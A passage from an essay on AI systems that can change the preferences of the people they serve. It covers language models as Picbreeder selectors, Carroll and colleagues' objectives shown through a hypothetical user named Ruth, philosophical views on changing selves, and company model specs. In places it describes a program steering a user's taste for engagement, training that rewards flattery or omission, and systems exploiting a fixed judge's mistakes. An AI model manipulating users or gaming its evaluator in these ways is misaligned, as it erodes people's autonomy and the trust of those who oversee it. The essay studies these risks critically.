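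Replacing a quarter of the model's selection steps with random actions also raised visual coverage, to 0.638, while the pictures stayed about as recognisable. So part of the gap can close without anything that resembles a change of taste.

The results with 1,000 personalities look better than they are, because between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were busy, uninterpretable patterns, usually grey. In an archive of 2,000, that is 200 to 400 pictures, enough to affect a score that depends on unusual pictures. The patterns may also inflate semantic coverage, because a model could describe similar ones in very different ways. These archives had slightly higher semantic coverage than the human archive (0.734 against 0.730), but this isn't good evidence that the models matched people's range of ideas.

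### Two routes to a car

Earle and colleagues compare the ancestry of a car that people bred with the ancestry of a car from the model's archive. The human lineage goes from a face to an eye, then a frog, then the car. The model titled the pictures in its lineage Chrome Bird, Driver's Seat, Dashboard View, Vintage Chrome, Chrome Insignia, Vintage Hood Ornament, Chrome Roadster, Chrome Speedster and Chrome Streamliner.

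The subject changes more from picture to picture in the human lineage. The model's lineage stays close to cars from its second picture onwards, and six of its nine titles contain the word "chrome". But this comparison covers only one pair of lineages and only published pictures, so we can't see what happened during the sessions.

The model's lineage does include one clear change of subject, from a bird to a driver's seat. The program didn't show titles to later sessions, so the instance that branched the bird received the image without the title the previous instance had given it. A new interpretation of an ambiguous picture may have been enough to change the lineage's subject. The same could be true when people branch a stranger's image.

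The researchers collected a sentence or two of reasoning for each choice, but they didn't measure how often the model's goal changed during a session or test whether it ranked the same pictures differently at the beginning and the end. The experiment therefore compares archives but doesn't measure preference drift in people or models.

### Fixed weights and changing verdicts

Other researchers had already used language models to judge what is interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that models trained on vast amounts of human data capture human notions of interestingness. *OMNI* (2023), whose authors include Lehman and Stanley, used GPT-3 and GPT-4 to choose tasks for an AI agent to learn, because an agent could learn endless minor variations of a task and no one had found a good formula for which ones were worthwhile. *OMNI* also proposed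 updating the judge with human feedback, since a system that optimises for a fixed judge may exploit the judge's mistakes.

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this to tasks that a language model writes as computer code:

1. The program picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn.
2. A language model proposes a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard, and the program turns it into a simulated world.
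3. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the program discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. An agent tries to learn the task, and the result goes into the archive.

The judge's weights are fixed, but its verdict on a given task can change as the archive grows. Kicking a ball into a goal may be interesting when the archive is nearly empty but redundant once it holds 50 similar tasks. Scores in novelty search change in the same way.

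In tests that assumed agents could learn every task, the full system produced a wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgments of interestingness. Faldor and colleagues report that the system kept producing interesting new tasks for as long as they could afford to run it, but a language model judged which tasks were interesting. They leave open whether such a judge would work well far beyond its human training data. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) later used vision-language models to guide a search for lifelike computer simulations, described in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*.

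Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, are more doubtful about relying on such judges. They call interestingness a moving target because it depends on what the learner already knows, so something that taught the learner a lot yesterday may be boring today. They accept that language models have worked as judges in practice, but say that the models mainly estimate what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what an AI system would learn most from. They also doubt that the models can recognise promising directions in areas that people haven't explored.

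This is a good argument against a judge that always gives the same picture the same score, but a weaker one against fixed weights, because a judge with fixed weights can also take the learner's progress as an input. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, in a theoretical model of data compression, that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. A program could use a rule like this to abandon can lids once they stopped leading to anything new, without ever changing the rule.

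### Lack of change or lack of variety

Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, published a post about the experiment, also called *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026). The post says that the models often refine an existing idea when they could abandon it for something unexpected. This fits Stanley's view that discovery requires people to give up their aims, and the can lids are a good example of what happens when a selector keeps its aims. But the post also says nobody fully understands what the models lack.

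The results with personalities and random choices suggest that much of the gap comes from too little variety. Thousands of people with different tastes probably used Picbreeder, while the default runs used one model with one prompt. Even if no user's taste had changed, the human archive might have been more varied.

Evidence from mathematics also suggests that a fixed judge can remain useful for years. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied which results mathematicians single out, for example by stating them in a paper's introduction. A formula based on features of the results and their proofs, fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018, predicted these choices just as well in papers from late 2025 and 2026. A language model's ratings also predicted authors' choices in papers that appeared after its release, so it wasn't just remembering them. However, these are the choices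 of a whole profession, and individual mathematicians may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out.

The same study shows that fixed judges are weak at telling close variants apart. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with close variants written by a language model, and left out the trivial ones, the judge ranked the real theorem first in only 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected from random choice. A Picbreeder menu also consists mostly of close variants, so a model may miss the small difference that makes one of them worth breeding.

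The judge was also poor at identifying important definitions, scoring 0.549 where chance is 0.5. Counting how often later results used a definition worked better, scoring 0.677. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content, but value definitions for the work they make possible. Stepping stones in Picbreeder are more like definitions, because their value depends on the images later evolved from them.

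Models with better perception might do better at this. The smaller models that Earle and colleagues tried tended towards visual noise, which supports the idea that ability matters. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept choosing mushroom shapes, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better selector. Both models have since been superseded, so the comparison is weak evidence about what today's models would do.

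The networks' internal structure gives another reason not to assume that a selector's own weights need to change. Earle and colleagues examined a skull from one of the model-run archives. When they varied single weights in its network, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, unlike the one that Kumar, Clune and colleagues had trained by gradient descent. However, no single weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some do in the human-bred Skull. The model-bred skull was also cruder to begin with, and the program grew its network with NEAT, so the selector may not be the only reason the picture changed smoothly.

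The case for variety is stronger than the case for changing taste, because Earle and colleagues varied the number of personalities but not whether a personality could change. To test the effect of change, they could start every run with the same 1,000 personalities and revise them after each session in only half the runs. This would be expensive, since a run with full memory that produces about 10,000 pictures costs around $10,000.

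### Standing in for one person

A model that finds interesting pictures might still be a poor substitute for a particular person. *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model* (Krol and McCormack, 2026) compared a small vision-language model with a professional artist. The artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons of 100 abstract line drawings, and the model compared every pair. Their overall rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

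The model did much worse on the artist's favourites. Its top five drawings included none of the artist's top five, and the two top tens had only about one drawing in common. Many of the 100 drawings were messy and easy to rank low, which makes a high overall correlation less impressive. Breeding programs depend mainly on the top of the ranking, because most of the parents come from there.

The artist also used the model to breed new drawings and could rewrite its instructions, for example to ask for butterflies. The model does the repetitive picking, and the person can still change the goal. But the model didn't always follow instructions, and often moved towards dark, dense drawings even when the artist told it to avoid them. Krol and McCormack measured the artist's taste only once, so they couldn't test whether the model would keep up with a change.

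A stand-in that learned someone's taste once and kept selecting for them indefinitely would risk reward lock-in. Researchers who simulate users of recommender systems have tried to build stand-ins that change. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulated users that each have a written profile of their interests and a memory of past choices. A language model periodically reviews this memory and updates the profile. The model's weights stay fixed, but the simulated user's preferences can change in response to what the recommender shows.

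Such changes are hard to simulate realistically. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured how much the interests of real and synthetic users changed from one day to the next over three months. Its drift score is 0 if the topics of interest are the same on both days and 1 if they have none in common. Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic users 0.17, and the synthetic users' interests changed more abruptly when they did change. But someone who watches football on Saturday and cooking videos on Sunday may have the same taste on both days, so a simulator could match the real users' score by switching topics more often, without any change in its taste.

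## Which of a person's changing preferences should count?

Engineers who could perfectly simulate how someone's interests change would still have to decide which of those interests to serve. Suppose Ruth opens an image-breeding program wanting to make alien faces. Its menus offer her more and more wheels and headlights, until she loves cars and has lost interest in aliens. The program could go on making cars for her, or its designers could decide that it shouldn't profit from a taste it created.

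Some invented numbers make the options easier to compare. Suppose the program can show plain menus, bred at random from whatever Ruth picks, or car menus, which it fills with car-like pictures. One round of car menus turns her into a car lover for good, while plain menus leave her taste alone. She rates each round like this:

| | Plain menus | Car menus |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth when she wants alien faces | 5 | 0 |
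| Ruth when she loves cars | 2 | 9 |

### Six more ways to score the program

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. Over ten rounds with Ruth, car menus score higher on real-time reward (81 points against 50), and plain menus score higher on initial reward (50 against 0). The table shows what the system should do under each of the other six objectives, using plain menus to represent a system that does nothing. The last column shows the results if the calculation starts again today, now that Ruth loves cars.

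| Objective | How it scores the program | From the start | From today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Every round by the taste she ends up with | Cars (90 against 50) | Cars |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each round by the taste she would have had by then with plain menus | Plain (50 against 0) | Cars |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each round by her taste at the time, but the program must not alter how her taste develops | Plain (car menus break the rule) | Cars |
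| Myopic reward | The current round only, by her taste at the time | Plain (5 against 0) | Cars |
| Privileged reward | Every round by one taste that engineers choose, here her taste for aliens | Plain (50 against 0) | Plain |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every taste she could come to have rates at least as highly as plain menus | Plain (car menus fail) | Cars |

Most of the objectives that protect Ruth's first taste at the start stop protecting it once she has lost it. If her change is permanent, love of cars is the only taste she can now have, so no taste she could have counts against car menus. Engineers who want these objectives to protect people have to start the calculation before the program affects those people, and they may have no record of what people liked then.

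Final reward is a reasonable choice in that people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores how Ruth felt along the way, so converting her gives a higher score even in a session of one round (9 against 5). Under real-time reward, it takes three rounds for converting her to score higher. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. Training can then reward anything that wins the annotator over, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out information.

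Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid reward lock-in by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose Ruth had an even chance of coming to love cars by the sixth round with plain menus. From then on, car menus score 4.5 on average and plain menus 3.5, so the program shows her cars even if she still wants aliens. Carroll and colleagues also object that the objective gives a system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and that it can still cause unwanted influence. For example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant pushes him into poetry.

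Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, including helpful influence. If the program noticed that an alien's eyes were turning into wheels, it couldn't point this out to Ruth, because she might then come to love cars sooner than she would have by chance. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

Myopic reward protects Ruth only because she dislikes the first car menu. If she had rated it 6, the program would have shown it immediately, no matter how seeing it changed her taste afterwards.

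With privileged reward, the result depends on which taste the engineers choose. One proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), in which an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That might settle what Derek should do, but it's hard to see what Ruth could learn that would settle whether aliens are better than cars. Derek's case also shows that a system serving a privileged taste can lead the person away from that taste.

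ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when every round is scored according to taste θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one taste without making it worse for another.

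This test allows some influence. Suppose the program could also show mixed menus, with sharper aliens next to a few cars, which Ruth would rate 6 while she wants aliens and 4 once she loves cars. Ten rounds of these would score 60 by her first taste and 40 by her second, against 50 and 20 for plain menus, so they pass even if they change her taste. But the test compares only totals. One round of car menus followed by nine of mixed menus scores 54 and 45, so it also passes, even though the single round of car menus is enough to convert her.

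More often, the rule is too strict. It rejects an option if any taste the person could reach counts against it, even a taste that only a very manipulative program would produce. In the examples of Bob and Diana, it allows the program only to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and argues that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. It suggests that no objective may avoid both problems. If a person's later tastes count, a system can gain by creating them. But a system that lets earlier tastes block any change can't help people who would be glad to have changed. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

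### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers have mostly asked how people should make choices for themselves when their preferences will change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if they still feel like it then. Ruth's wish for alien faces was probably similar. If so, it lapsed when she lost interest, and nobody wrongs her earlier self by making cars instead.

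Other wishes are meant to hold even if the person changes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. In Parfit's more dramatic case, a young Russian nobleman will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her.

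The scores in Ruth's example don't capture this distinction. The 0 she gave car menus applies to every later round, although she might have said, "If I love cars by then, show me cars." Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changing one's preferences, and suggest extending it. But Parfit's distinction doesn't settle Ruth's case, because a conditional wish lapses in the same way whether she got bored or the program gradually weakened it.

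In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew compares a person's past, present and future selves to the members of a group and takes a weighted average of their values. If Ruth's earlier taste has weight w and her present taste has weight 1 − w, plain menus score 2 + 3w per round and car menus score 9 − 9w. The program should therefore show cars unless her earlier taste gets more than about 58% of the weight.

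That threshold depends on comparing ratings by two different selves. If Ruth used to be more enthusiastic about everything and would have rated plain menus 10 instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 41%. Pettigrew is mainly concerned with people choosing for themselves, so he doesn't have to consider an outside party that profits from one of the selves.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices, such as having a first child, that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. Someone facing such a choice can't simply consult their present preferences. Paul suggests they ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. Ruth could have agreed to something like this kind of discovery by choosing a setting marked "surprise me", without knowing it would lead to cars.

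Her own case is easier than that of parenthood, because the program could have shown her a finished car and asked what she thought. Paul and Cass Sunstein have also examined the idea that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off by their own judgment. If the nudge changes a person's preferences, it also changes the standard they use to judge whether they are better off.

Nora Ammann's work on the "value change problem" comes closest to Ruth's situation. Ammann considers a value change illegitimate if it damages a person's ability to take part in, or object to, the process that changes their values. Ruth steers that process when the menus are plain, because she gets more aliens if she keeps picking them. With car menus, she can pick the most alien-looking picture every time and still get cars. Engineers could measure this difference by changing a user's picks in a copy of the session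 and checking how much the later menus change.

### Telling discovery from manipulation

Suppose Ruth sees the same menus in two sessions. In one, random mutation turns the eyes into wheels. In the other, the program puts the wheels there because it has learned that car lovers save more pictures. Ruth makes the same picks and ends up with the same taste in both, so no test based only on what happened on her screen can tell the two sessions apart.

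Awareness helps if it means knowing why the program chose those menus. Ruth saw every picture, but in the second session she didn't know what the program had left out or what it was designed to achieve. A notice reading "we chose these pictures because people who come to like them stay longer" might have been enough to make her leave. Requiring her to notice the change in her taste would be too strict, because ordinary exposure can change people's liking for paintings they don't remember seeing, and nobody thinks a museum manipulates its visitors by displaying paintings.

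Reversibility is a better guide to how serious an influence is than to whether it is legitimate. If the program had deceived Ruth into liking cars and her old taste came back in a week, it would still have deceived her. There was nothing wrong with showing her that an eye can turn into a wheel, even though she can never unlearn it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, puts the most weight on reasons. It defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion.

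This works well for beliefs, but people rarely argue themselves into liking a picture. Showing Ruth a car could count as a demonstration, because it lets her find out whether she likes it. She learns very little from the two-hundredth car that she didn't learn from the tenth, though it may still affect her taste. So it is a warning sign when a program keeps showing people the same kind of thing long after they have learned what it is like.

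Ruth's later approval of her new taste isn't enough either, because Bob is also happy as a conspiracy theorist. Her approval would count for more if she gave it after learning how the program chose the menus and spending some time away from it. If she would also have agreed beforehand to let the program surprise her, few objections would remain.

None of these tests works alone. The most useful combination is probably to ask whether the program chose its menus for their effect on Ruth's taste, and whether she would accept that if she knew. In the session with random mutation, the program didn't choose menus for that effect, so Ruth simply discovered something. In the other session it did, so it needs her informed agreement, and her enjoyment of the cars doesn't count as agreement.

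### Safeguards and what they cost

Designers can reduce the harm from mistakes about Ruth's taste without deciding which taste is right. Picbreeder does this by keeping earlier pictures available to branch from, so Ruth can keep a line of aliens and a line of cars. Secretan and colleagues wanted to accumulate pictures that interested at least one user, and didn't expect users to agree on a best one. They warn that systems that pool users' votes can produce mediocre results when preferences conflict. Averaging Ruth's two tastes could likewise give her a half-alien car that she would never have wanted.

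This takes little storage, because each picture is only a small network. By 2011, users had been through more than 140,000 generations. However, a branch preserves only the picture, and Ruth may never want to return to her old aliens. If she does, she has to find them among thousands of other images. Designers also can't do this for every kind of system. For example, if an assistant has persuaded someone to change careers, it can't restore the old career from a saved copy.

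The program could also put an early alien back on every menu. This would take one of the 15 places and show whether Ruth still passes over pictures she used to choose. But repeated exposure can also change taste, so seeing the aliens again may revive her interest in them or put her off them further.

A third option is to leave some menus unoptimised. If two of every ten rounds must be plain, Ruth the car lover loses 14 of the 90 points she could have had. In return, engineers get some menus that the program didn't choose for their effect on her. The program still has an incentive to change her taste, though. If it scores real-time reward and starts with a car menu, it earns 67 points over ten rounds by converting her, against 50 for leaving her alone.

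A horizon of two rounds removes the incentive to convert Ruth in this example, because converting her then earns 9 points and plain menus earn 10. But the program then can't plan anything useful that takes longer. For example, it might be able to breed a much better alien by first showing three dull menus worth 3 points each, after which every menu would be worth 8. Over ten rounds that would earn 65 points, against 50 for plain menus, but a program that looks only two rounds ahead would never start breeding that alien.

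Designers could also limit what the program learns about its user. A program with no model of its user, such as Picbreeder, can't predict which menus would change someone's taste, though it could still learn from thousands of other users that car menus lead to more saved pictures. It also can't detect that Ruth has grown bored or estimate what she would have liked without its influence. Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both require this estimate.

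Carroll and colleagues argue that ignoring preference change doesn't solve the problem, just as hiding people's race or sex from an algorithm doesn't make it fair. Their warning is reasonable for systems that learn from how people respond, but Picbreeder isn't one of them. The safest designs may be those that give up the most personalisation, and companies have commercial reasons not to choose them.

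### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 edition, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

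The Spec also has "red lines" that users can't remove. These prohibit using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the old one and reports that the red lines haven't changed (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

Other parts of the Spec encourage models to follow a user's preferences. A new subsection covers how models should use past conversations and memories to infer what someone wants, and most of the old style rules are gone so that style can adapt to the user. If Ruth's assistant remembered that she loves cars, it would probably make her more of them. Mowshowitz notes that models shouldn't overgeneralise from someone's history or let it override the details of a request, so if Ruth asked for a face, the assistant should still make one.

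According to the most relevant passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, a model should consider what the user might think after learning more or taking more time, and raise this when appropriate. For example, it might point out to someone about to send an angry email that they could regret it. But the model mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

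This is a good answer to the main danger of privileged reward, because the model can use its idea of a more thoughtful Ruth to ask her a question but not to overrule her. The approach works best when there is a clear moment of decision, as with the email. But Ruth came to love cars without ever deciding to, through a long series of small picks, none of which seemed worth stopping to think about.

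Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Ruth's case would be a useful addition. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and be wary of promoting its own views. It adds that nudging people towards those views could have an outsized effect on society because Claude talks with so many of them, and it warns against a "homogenization of views".

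It comes closer to Ruth's problem when it discusses engagement. Claude shouldn't encourage excessive use or reliance when this isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. These standards could apply to someone whose attachment to a chatbot grows over a month, even if no single conversation was manipulative.

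Neither the constitution's definition of manipulation nor the Spec's passage on reflection directly addresses gradual changes in taste. Anthropic's definition covers attempts to influence beliefs or actions, but a taste for cars is neither a belief nor an action, and a program can produce that taste without trying to. Both passages also guide what a model does in a conversation, while a change like Ruth's can build up over many sessions and then affect the comparisons used to train the next model. To apply Anthropic's standard of reflection to Ruth, somebody would have to explain to her how the program chose her menus, give her a few weeks away from it, and then ask whether she wants to continue with cars or go back to the aliens.
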